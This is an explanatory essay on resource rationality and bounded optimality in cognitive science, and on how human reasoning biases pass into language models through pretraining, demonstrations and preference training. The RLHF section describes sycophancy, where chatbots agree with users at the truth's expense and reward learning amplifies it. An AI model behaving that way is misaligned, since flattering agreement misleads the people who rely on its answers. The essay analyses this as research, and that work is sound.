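# Resource rationality and the human reasoning errors AI should not inherit

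## How human reasoning errors reach AI systems

Resource rationality is a theory in cognitive science that the best way to think is the one that best balances the quality of the result against the time and computation spent reaching it. By this standard, some well-known human errors result from sensible shortcuts, while others are still plain failures.

The distinction matters outside psychology because language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. When those people make systematic errors, a model can learn the errors along with the skills. Developers therefore need a standard for deciding which habits of human reasoning an AI should adopt.

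### The classical standard

The traditional standard combines logic, probability theory and expected utility. A rational person in this sense, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe the tradition, reasons by the laws of logic, handles uncertainty by the laws of probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the decider's point of view. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

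EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) lists the four axioms behind the rule of maximizing expected utility. Completeness means that a person can rank any two options. Transitivity means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that a change in probability can offset any outcome, however good or bad. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change how the person ranks them. A person acts as if maximizing expected utility if, and only if, their preferences satisfy all four axioms.

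A cognitive bias is a systematic deviation of human judgment or choice from a stated standard. Random errors would mostly cancel out across a large group, but a bias pushes many people in the same direction.

### The Linda problem

The most famous demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Students read a sketch of Linda, a fictitious woman who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then marked which of two statements was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% marked the second statement.

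That answer is wrong whatever the facts about Linda, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five in a hundred women who fit the sketch are bank tellers, at most five in a hundred are feminist bank tellers. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), and psychologists call a violation of this rule the conjunction fallacy. The error also affects choices between bets. Tversky and Kahneman offered 60 students a choice between two hypothetical $10 bets, one on each statement. The prizes were the same, so the bet on "bank teller" had at least as high an expected utility, but 56% of the students chose the bet on "feminist bank teller".

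Perhaps the students heard "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", as people naturally might in conversation. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by having 119 other students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Rewording the plain statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" lowered the figure to 57%. So wording probably accounts for only some of the effect.

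Training and incentives also affect how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed it. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports significantly lower rates than originally found when participants had mild incentives, and a dramatic fall when they could consult one another, particularly in groups of three. It concludes that such violations may matter little for real economic decisions. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) nonetheless replicated the basic effect for Linda in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants.

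### Two explanations of the deviations

Decades before the Linda problem, the economist Herbert Simon argued that the classical standard of rationality does not describe real people. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the idea of "economic man", who knows his options, has stable preferences and can compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices that are at all complex. He proposed treating the mind's limits as fixed conditions of the problem, much as an animal's top speed limits what it can do.

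A person with such limits can often do well by looking for an option that is good enough, which is now called satisficing. A house seller who receives offers one at a time can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a similar procedure on chess, searching only for clearly winning positions. Sixteen moves in the middle game allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

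Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people judge probabilities using a few heuristics, which are simple procedures for judging or choosing that ignore some information or skip some computation. With one of these, representativeness, people judge how probable it is that Linda belongs to a group by how much she resembles its typical member. She resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, so people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller. Consistent with this account, when one group of students ranked eight statements about Linda by resemblance and another ranked them by probability, the two average rankings correlated at 0.98.

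Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general but also a source of "severe and systematic errors". They left open how to weigh the usefulness against the errors. Lieder and Griffiths complain that much of the later work in this line attributed biases to limited minds without specifying which limit produced which bias. Simon's successors instead built the limits into the standard of rationality, and resource rationality belongs to that tradition.

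### Three routes into a model

Human judgment enters a language model at three points in its training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it written by people. If writers regularly make the same error in the same kind of passage, the model predicts those passages more accurately by reproducing the error, so training makes it more likely to do so.

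Next, people write demonstrations of good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. An annotator who commits the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem writes that error into the demonstration.

The third route is through comparisons. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs to predict which one people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This is called preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists demonstrations, comparisons and optimization as the three standard steps. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but the best known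 of them, direct preference optimization, still relies on the same link between choices and rewards (Xing, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, 2026).

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that models can pick up human biases by any of these routes. How strongly they do so has to be measured. The comparison route is worth examining first because developers who use it have written down an explicit theory of how people err.

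### The preference formula

That theory is a single formula. Let r(A) be the true reward of output A, meaning how good it really is by the rater's own lights. Then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β, which is never negative, is the rationality parameter: it fixes how reliably choices follow reward. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin, and at a very large β the rater almost always picks the better output. At β = 1, a rater facing two equally good outputs splits 50–50, a reward gap of 1 gives the better output 73% of the choices, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

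Some allowance for error is necessary. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for modeling annotators as "noisily rational", which is that they make mistakes. In effect, the formula describes a rater who perceives the true rewards but chooses with some random error. This rater errs often when two outputs are close in reward and rarely when they are far apart, and is never more likely to choose the worse output than the better one. Developers usually set one β for all raters and all comparisons, which, as Horter and colleagues note, treats human error as uniform noise. The rater in the formula is very different from Simon's limited chooser. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person who fitted the formula perfectly would have to estimate every reward perfectly.

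The approach works well when errors are truly random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparison labels, in which noise drawn from this family of formulas changed 33.6% of them. The trend that the paper's theory predicts for reward learning still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The trend can therefore survive errors in a third of the labels if those errors follow the formula.

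### How a shared error becomes a preference

Now put Linda into preference training. The prompt asks which statement is more probable. Output A answers "feminist bank teller" and output B answers "bank teller". Suppose the raters choose as Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates did, so that 85% prefer A. Training the reward model means finding rewards that reproduce this figure. With β = 1,

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

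and the wrong answer receives the higher reward.

Raters who all know the right answer but slip at random on 15% of their labels prefer B 85% of the time, and the same calculation gives B a lead of 1.73. The two groups are equally consistent and differ only in which answer they favor, so no one could tell from the labels alone which majority reflects knowledge and which reflects a fallacy.

Collecting more labels makes matters worse because it increases certainty about the wrong ranking. The standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.28 with 100 labels and about 0.03 with 10,000. Changing β does not correct the ranking either. Halving it to 0.5 doubles the fitted gap to 3.47, still in favor of A. Because β cannot be negative, the formula never assigns the lower-reward output more than half of the choices, so any error that most raters share is fitted as a preference.

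After accepting the conjunction rule, one of Tversky and Kahneman's students remarked, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Developers who collect comparisons also ask only for opinions, which the formula then turns into the training target.

An experiment by Horter and colleagues tested how strongly biased labels can affect a model. They took test questions designed to elicit 29 cognitive biases, paired a correct answer with a biased one for each, and simulated the raters' labels. The original small language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary preference training, it did so 47.9% of the time if the labels had favored each answer equally often, but only 1.8% of the time if they had favored the biased answer three times out of four. Training had turned a three-quarters majority in the labels into an almost total preference in the model, and fixed values of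 β from 0.1 to 1 all gave about the same result. Real raters may not be so uniformly wrong across so many kinds of question, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the problem in commercial systems.

An error can affect a trained model even if most raters don't make it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a case where raters' preferences between two responses should split 50–50, but some shared pressure, such as prolonged stress, moves the split to 53–47. The fitted reward gap shifts by only 0.12. In the idealized final stage of training, however, the odds of the favored response rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured whether rater stress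 has this effect, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

Developers cannot rely on a poor fit to reveal raters' errors. Xing proves that the formula can fit raters' choices exactly even when they respond to some fixed surface appeal in each output, such as a familiar format, as well as to its real merit. The fitted score is then merit plus appeal, and it ranks two outputs wrongly whenever the worse one's advantage in appeal is larger than the difference in merit that raters noticed.

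Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users at the expense of the truth, looks like an example of this in deployed systems. In existing preference data analyzed by Sharma and colleagues (cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk), raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how reward learning can then pick up the rule that "agreement is good", even from data that cover both sides of an issue. Raters' preference for agreement may come partly from those who share the user's misconception and sincerely mark the agreeable answer as better.

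### A tempting answer

If some biases are by-products of good shortcuts and others are not, a reasonable starting policy is to keep the good shortcuts and drop the defects. A defect here is a recurring way of reasoning that leads to mistakes even though a better procedure was available within the same budget of time, computation, memory and data. This policy will need correcting because the budget in that definition is a human one. Horter and colleagues observe that language models do not work under the limits of time and resources that push people toward these heuristics. A shortcut that helps a hurried person may therefore be of no use to a machine, and a machine may need shortcuts that no person uses because it has limits of its own.

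## What resource rationality and bounded optimality mean

The classical standard ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Suppose someone offers a small prize for naming a remote digit of π. The standard requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so they would have to compute the digit even if the work cost more than the prize. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

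Computer scientists avoided much of the difficulty by judging the program that produces decisions instead of judging each decision separately.

### Bounded optimality

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; originally 1987) describes a computer that controls treatment for a patient in intensive care. Before starting an expensive treatment, the computer needs the probability that the patient has a certain condition. It can run random simulations, which give the more precise estimate in the long run, or use a simplified model, which gives a rough estimate sooner. Horvitz lowered the value of each estimate to account for the harm done by waiting. Simulation is worth more as long as the patient can wait a little. If the patient's oxygen suddenly drops, waiting does more harm and the simplified model becomes the better choice, although neither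 method's accuracy has changed. Horvitz sketched the curves of value over time rather than measuring them, but the reversal requires only that one method be better early and the other better late.

For Horvitz, a system was bounded-optimal if it always picked the available strategy with the highest value after such costs. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, applied the idea to whole programs:

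l* = argmax over l ∈ L_M of V(l, M, E)

Here M is a machine, L_M is the set of all programs it can run, and E is the environment, or a range of environments weighted by probability. V(l, M, E) is the value of everything that happens when program l runs on machine M in environment E. "Argmax" picks out the program with the highest value. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine could run would do better.

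Chess shows why the restriction to L_M matters. A perfectly rational player would always make the move with the highest expected score, but no program can play like this, because computing uses up time on the clock. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move but, as Russell and Subramanian put it, might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Bounded optimality requires only the best program that the machine can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold a huge but finite number of programs, and at least one of them scores at least as well as every other under tournament rules, so some program always meets the standard, even if nobody knows which one.

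Russell and Subramanian were able to identify the best program for simple machines. The program chooses among ready-made procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q. If each second of delay reduces the result's value by c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct. If the deadline is known, it runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a six-second deadline, the second is best. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, running only the second is worth 0.25 on average and running only the third is worth 0.21, because the third is more often too late.

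Strict bounded optimality can be fragile, since a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser version. A program meets it if, given a machine some fixed number of times faster, it can match every rival running on the original machine on hard enough problems.

### The equations for minds

Lieder and Griffiths put a brain in place of the machine. Lieder and Griffiths first define the best mind for a brain B in an environment E:

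m* = argmax over m ∈ M_B of 𝔼[u(l_T)]

M_B is the set of minds that the brain could biologically support. These minds share a limited stock of basic operations. People can count and recall, but Lieder and Griffiths assume that they cannot simply apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The minds also share a limited speed and perhaps other limits, such as a small working memory. The life history l_T is the sequence of situations a person passes through until life ends at time T, and u is the value of that history to the person. 𝔼 is the average over the ways life might go. The world keeps changing while the person thinks, so a slow mind does worse even if all its conclusions are right.

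Nobody can optimize over a lifetime in practice, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic for a single judgment or choice:

h* = argmax over h ∈ H_B of 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)]

H_B contains the heuristics that the brain can execute. The first average is the expected value of a heuristic's result, such as a judgment, a decision or a revised belief. It depends on the environment and on the person's starting point (their observations and prior beliefs). The second average is the expected value of the mental capacity that the heuristic takes up. In it, t_h is how long the heuristic runs, ρ is how much capacity it uses or blocks in that time, and λ is the value of one unit of that capacity for one unit of time. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* also uses a simpler version, expected reward minus a fixed amount per unit of time, which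 has the same form as Russell and Subramanian's q − ct.

The cost of thinking is an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives a case in which this cost is at least as large as any gain from thinking. A person has 100 seconds, needs one second to carry out each choice, earns $1 for a correct choice and loses nothing for a wrong one. If they guess at random between two options, they make 100 choices and earn $50 on average. If they think for one second before each choice, they have time for only 50 choices, so they earn at most $50 even if every choice is correct.

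So far the environment has been a given, but people know theirs only through limited experience. Lieder and Griffiths' last equation therefore averages over the environments that a person's information i leaves open:

h* = argmax over h ∈ H_B of 𝔼_{E|i}[𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)]]

The information includes what a person has learned directly, what they have learned from others, and what evolution has built in. Judging a habit against this information, rather than against the actual environment, makes the standard more forgiving. A driver who has only ever known dry roads may have the best braking habit that her experience supports and still skid on her first icy morning. Anyone who calls a habit resource-rational therefore has to say whether they are judging it against the person's information or the actual environment.

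*The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book-length statement of the theory. In a review of the book, Ramamoorthy (2026) summarizes the standard as an agent using "the best algorithm it can afford".

### From equation to experiment

Lieder and Griffiths turn the equations into a research method with five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves, and what a correct solution would be.
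2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use to approximate the solution, with the cost of each and the value of greater accuracy.
3. Find the procedure in that class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do, including how long they take.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the description of the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, until the model is accurate enough or already includes the known limits in a sensible way.

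The fifth step allows a researcher to conclude that people fall well short. It also lets the researcher keep adding limits until a bias looks sensible, so the limits need support from evidence other than the bias itself. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a methodological device rather than a new norm for grading people's judgments. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard treats it as both, and its authority as a norm is disputed.

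### How many samples to take

A choice between two options illustrates the first three steps. Choosing the correct option is worth 1. The person can call possible outcomes to mind one at a time, and each of these mental samples independently favors the correct option with probability 0.7. The person decides in advance how many samples to take, then chooses the option that most of them favor.

With one sample, the person is right 70% of the time. With three, the majority is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

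0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 0.837 for five samples and 0.874 for seven. Even numbers are wasteful. If a coin settles ties, two samples are exactly as accurate as one, and four are as accurate as three. Subtracting the total cost of the samples from the accuracy gives the net value of each policy:

| Samples | Accuracy | Net value at 0.05 per sample | Net value at 0.03 | Net value at 0.02 |
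|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | **0.650** | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | **0.694** | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.687 | **0.737** |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.524 | 0.664 | 0.734 |

If a correct answer scores 1 and each sample subtracts 0.05, it is best to act on the first thought, even though the person will be wrong three times in ten and more samples would reduce the errors. At 0.03 per sample, three samples are best, and at 0.02, five are. Going from one sample to three adds 0.084 to accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if each extra sample subtracts less than 0.042. Above 0.20 per sample, even the first subtracts more than it adds, and the person should toss a coin.

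The best number of samples depends not only on the penalty per sample but also on how accurate each sample is and how much a correct choice is worth. At a penalty of 0.02, five samples were best in the earlier example. If each sample is instead right with probability 0.9, three are enough, because the first few nearly always agree. If that probability is only 0.55, one is best, because further samples add too little to offset the penalty. At a penalty of 0.05, doubling the value of a correct choice raises the best number from one to five.

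The result also depends on which procedures the person can carry out. If they can stop as soon as two samples agree, they get the accuracy of three samples while taking only 2.42 on average. With 0.05 deducted per sample, the net value is 0.663, compared with 0.650 for a single sample. Acting on the first thought can therefore be the best policy for someone who has to fix the number of samples in advance, but a defect in someone who can keep count and stop early. Whether a shortcut is a good policy depends on budget, environment and goals, and has to be worked out again when any of them changes.

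The example simplifies the model in *One and Done?*, where the samples come from the person's own beliefs, which are only partly reliable. If those beliefs give one option a 70% chance of being correct, even someone who consulted them perfectly would be right only 70% of the time. Extra samples therefore help less than in the table, which strengthens the case for taking few. Vul and colleagues averaged over easy and hard choices in which a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. They found that one sample is best if carrying out a choice takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. Letting the simulated decider stop early hardly changed the expected number of samples.

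For the fourth step, Vul and colleagues turned to earlier experiments on everyday predictions. In one, participants estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as actual baking times do, as expected if each person drew only one or a few samples. The same pattern could arise if each person remembered a different few cakes, but repeated guesses by one person also show independent errors, which fixed differences in memory would not explain.

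### Satisficing, ecological rationality and rational analysis

Simon's satisficing is the closest of several older ideas to resource rationality, but it is a procedure, while resource rationality is a standard for choosing among procedures. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes a traveler who books the first acceptable hotel room within five miles of a conference, and so may miss a superb $100 room six miles away. Whether the rule is still a good one depends on how much longer a fuller search would take and how much better a room it would find. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information takes time or other resources, though it is not bounded-optimal for other problems.

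Treating "good enough" as the standard itself has odd results. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Michael Slote's example of a woman who could sell her house for more, with no extra delay or risk, but declines because her price is already satisfactory. Resource rationality wouldn't justify her refusal, because she would give up nothing to get the higher price. Russell and Subramanian made a related criticism of Simon's work. His approach allowed people to compute the best threshold for some problems, but it kept the decider's design fixed, so they couldn't check whether another kind of procedure would do better.

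Ecological rationality, a research program associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, grew out of Simon's work. It holds that people do well with simple heuristics because those heuristics exploit the structure of natural environments. *Inquiry under bounds* makes the same point about processes in general, which can be fast and accurate in one environment but slow and inaccurate in another. Resource rationality agrees that the environment matters but usually gives a different reason for using simple rules. For Lieder and Griffiths, the main reason is that they save effort. Ecological rationality also stresses less-is-more effects, in which a simple rule gives better answers than a complex one. Thorstad lists saving effort and less-is-more effects as separate reasons for using heuristics. When thinking takes less effort, only the rules that give better answers keep their advantage.

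The two programs also find their heuristics in different ways. Researchers on ecological rationality have mostly proposed candidates and tested where each works. Lieder and his colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best procedure in a given environment. For choices among gambles, the search produced several known heuristics and a new one. A person using the new heuristic checks only what each gamble pays on the most likely outcome, and takes the first gamble for which that payoff is about 16 cents or more. This is optimal when reading a payoff costs the equivalent of one cent, no payoff is above 25 cents and one outcome is much likelier than the rest. In a later experiment, people used the heuristic very often in the environments that favored it. This is better support than an explanation fitted to a known habit, because the researchers derived the heuristic before they looked for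 it in people.

In rational analysis, a method developed by the psychologist John Anderson, researchers derive the best possible behavior from a person's goals and environment, assuming as few mental limits as they can. Some apparent errors then turn out to be reasonable responses to the environments people normally live in. Because the method includes little about how people compute their answers, it cannot explain errors that arise because computing takes time and mental effort. Resource-rational analysis adds the mind's basic operations and the time and effort they take, so it predicts the procedure people use as well as their behavior.

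People can be resource-rational without weighing the costs and benefits of thinking before each decision. The economist George Stigler proposed that buyers weigh the time spent comparing prices against the money they expect to save. A buyer who did this consciously would have a second calculation to do on top of comparing prices. Lieder and Griffiths's equations describe which heuristic is best, but a person can use that heuristic without ever having compared it with another.

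### The regress problem

Choosing a heuristic also takes thought. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement, who must also decide which method to use and how to choose that method. Each new level seems as legitimate as the last, and a person who tried to settle them all would never save anything. This may be the kind of paradox Savage feared. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) states that a solution has to explain why it is rational to stop at some level, as people do every day.

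*A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) notes that choosing how to think about a problem is always at least as hard as the problem itself, and often harder. Horvitz also saw this regress, and wrote in a footnote that designers would have to limit higher-level effort. Russell and Subramanian deal with it by optimizing over programs. A designer may spend years comparing chess programs without using any of the program's time in a game.

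Lieder and Griffiths propose that, in people, evolution, childhood development and learning take the designer's place and have already found good procedures for most decisions, so a person never has to solve the equations. Part of this can be tested. In a series of experiments that Lieder summarizes, people who at first thought too little learned to think more, and people who thought too much learned to think less. His model of how they do it requires little computation. In it, a person uses past experience and a few features of the new problem to estimate how well each strategy will work and how long it will take, then picks the one with the best balance of the two.

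In one set of choices among gambles, Lieder and his colleagues estimated that people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. Lieder and Griffiths expect some shortfall because learning and evolution are limited too, and they grant that even a resource-rational mind might need heuristics for choosing heuristics. Their account explains how a finite creature can acquire good procedures without endless calculation. It helps much less with a new kind of problem, for which neither evolution nor experience has prepared a procedure, and it leaves open what would justify ending the calculation in that case.

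Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately. The best saving decision, the best method for reaching it and the best way to choose a method are three problems, each with its own answer, so a rational procedure can produce a choice that is still irrational. People face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberate at the higher ones.

Thorstad's example is the well-known bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take more effort than it is worth, so a sensible policy on when to check will miss some errors, and this may be one of them. In his view, a rational policy can still lead to an irrational answer.

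## Biases that limited time and computation can explain

Resource-rational explanations of biases are easier to invent than to test. The useful ones predict how a bias should change when people have more time or computation. A person who misjudges a risk because she had time to imagine only two outcomes should misjudge it less after imagining fifty. If more thinking makes no difference, something else is causing the bias.

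### Overweighting extreme events

People overestimate how often dramatic things happen. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, gives the example of a snorkeler who thinks far too much about sharks and not enough about the tiny worms on the coral reef. Tversky and Kahneman attributed such errors to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) asked why a sensible mind would recall extreme examples so easily.

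Most real decisions have too many possible outcomes for anyone to calculate an expected utility exactly. Lieder and colleagues assume that people instead imagine a few outcomes and average their utilities, and that imagining each outcome takes time.

The obvious way to sample outcomes is in proportion to their probability, so that an outcome with a 10% chance comes to mind 10% of the time. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the right answer, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, where the thrill of surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1 billion. The expected utility of playing is about −167 million, but an estimate based on a single sample would be either 1 or −1 billion, both far from the correct value. This scatter of estimates around their average is called variance.

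The chance that all of n samples miss the bullet is (5/6)ⁿ. With ten samples it is still 16%, and a person who has missed the bullet decides to play. It takes 38 samples to be 99.9% sure of considering the bullet and 51 to be 99.99% sure. (In his talk, Griffiths pairs 51 samples with 99.9%, but 38 are enough for that.)

Rarer disasters take many more samples to find. Suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of the same billion-point loss, and that nothing else about the ride matters much. The ride then loses about 1,000 points on average. A person who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of thinking of the crash.

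A better method, which statisticians call importance sampling, is to imagine important outcomes more often than they occur and give each imagined instance less weight to compensate. If an outcome is imagined five times as often as its probability warrants, each instance gets a fifth of the weight.

To find out how often each outcome should come to mind, Lieder and colleagues minimized the average squared error of the estimate, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. With s samples, squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s² and variance only in proportion to 1/s, so they concentrated on variance. The sampling frequencies q that make it smallest are

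q(o) ∝ p(o) · |Δu(o) − 𝔼[ΔU]|

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, Δu(o) is how much better or worse that outcome is than not acting, 𝔼[ΔU] is the average of this difference over all outcomes, and ∝ means "is proportional to". An outcome comes to mind more often the more probable it is and the further it lies from the average. Outcomes that could greatly change the estimate therefore appear in most sets of samples, so different sets give similar estimates.

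Nobody could use this formula directly, because it contains the average that the person is trying to find. A person could substitute the average from similar past decisions or, with nothing to go on, zero. With zero, the rule becomes

q(o) ∝ p(o) · |Δu(o)|

Lieder and colleagues call this procedure utility-weighted sampling. In Russian roulette, it samples the fatal outcome more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough.

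The resulting judgment is biased. The person divides by the total weight of the samples drawn, so the compensating weights work only relative to one another. With a single sample, the weight cancels out and the person treats the imagined outcome as certain. In Russian roulette, a person who imagines only being shot would estimate a loss of a billion, which is six times too high. The exaggeration does no harm in this case, because refusing to play is the right choice anyway.

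A milder gamble from the same paper makes it possible to calculate how the bias depends on the number of samples. The gamble offers a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1, and the alternative is a certain $1. Compared with the certain dollar, the gamble gains $98 or loses $2. If utility is proportional to money, winning comes to mind with probability

(0.1 × 98) / (0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 2) ≈ 0.84

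Someone who imagines two outcomes in this way, and picks whichever option they favor (tossing a coin if they disagree), takes the gamble 84% of the time. That is the right choice, since the gamble is worth $9 on average. Two samples drawn by plain probability would include a win only 19% of the time. But the person's belief about the chance of winning is far off:

| Samples | Average judged chance of winning (true chance 10%) |
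|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 50 | 11% |

If utility-weighted sampling causes the overestimation, the overestimation should fade as people imagine more outcomes. Once they have imagined many, doubling the number roughly halves the remaining bias.

A weakness in the derivation is that the argument for concentrating on variance assumes many samples, while the theory is about people who take few. With few samples, the case for the procedure rests on examples such as Russian roulette, in which exaggerating the stakes doesn't change the decision. In other cases, the exaggeration leads to a bad choice. When Lieder and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to buy a $2 Powerball ticket with an expected value of $1, the simulated people bought one almost half the time.

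### Testing the extreme-event account

Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and paid a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. Participants also rated how extreme each event was. Among the 78 who passed the attention checks, overestimation rose with extremity, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. On average, they put murders at about 160 times the true figure and suicides at about ten times, and underestimated the number of people who had moved home by half. But they did not significantly misjudge how common a major injury or serious illness was, even though they rated it 85% extreme.

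The more extreme events in this list were also mostly the rarer ones. People tend to overestimate how often rare things happen, whether or not they are extreme, because uncertain guesses tend toward the middle of the range. Experiments by Madan and colleagues, which Lieder and colleagues simulated with their model, avoid this problem. Participants chose repeatedly between doors that paid points. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two more doors had the equivalent losses. Although 40 and 0 were equally frequent, participants tended to recall the extreme outcomes first and to overestimate how often they occurred. They also took the risky door more often for gains (45% of the time) than for losses (35%), as if they gave too much weight to both the big win and the big loss. With four samples per decision, the model reproduced the direction of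 these effects but often exaggerated their size. For example, it implied that people would judge the 40-point win to occur 83% of the time.

*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* also used equally likely outcomes that participants learned from experience, but suggests instead that extreme outcomes may have more utility for people than standard theories assume. That would explain the bias in their choices without their imagining extreme outcomes more often. The memory results favor the sampling account, since participants with a stronger memory bias also showed a stronger bias in their choices. But this correlation could have another explanation, such as a common cause of both biases.

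A harder problem is that people who learn from experience often act as if rare events were rarer than they are. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* combined rarity with extremity and found that their effects added up, and that rarity had a considerably larger effect. Making a rare outcome extreme reduced this underweighting. Lieder and colleagues can accommodate underweighting, because people cannot recall a disaster they have never seen or have forgotten. Still, rare disasters were the main reason for wanting utility-weighted sampling, and people in these experiments gave rare outcomes too little weight.

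The model also applies, with mixed success, to gambles with stated odds. In the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of the independence axiom, most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenter removes the same 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, most people switch to the gamble. Utility-weighted sampling may explain this switch, because the 1% chance of getting nothing makes up 42% of the imagined outcomes in the first choice but no longer stands out in the second. However, the simulated people chose the certain $2,400 only 56% of the time, and after the change they preferred the gamble by just 50.4% to 49.6%, a much weaker reversal than real people show.

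In a competition to predict people's choices in 60 such problems, the sampling model's mean squared error was 0.027. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading descriptive theory of risky choice, had an error of 0.084. A version of that theory with built-in randomness had an error of 0.012, so accuracy in this competition is not a reason to prefer the sampling model. Its advantage is that Lieder and colleagues derived it from an argument about limited time and then applied it to memory, frequency judgments and choices.

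Lieder and colleagues estimated how many outcomes people imagine from the same kinds of behavior that the model has to explain, rather than measuring the number directly. The estimates ranged from one to ten across data sets. If imagining an outcome takes very little time, people should imagine many more and show much less bias. Lieder and colleagues conclude only that the biases could be resource-rational.

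Raising the number of samples directly would be a better test. *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* comes close. Participants sampled rare outcomes too often from lopsided distributions, and letting them take 20 samples instead of 10 reduced the errors in both their sampling and their estimates. This is only indirect support, because they were looking at numbers rather than imagining outcomes. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, also lists a counterintuitive prediction of the sampling model, that inconsistency increases with mental effort, so not every effect should shrink with effort.

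### Anchoring

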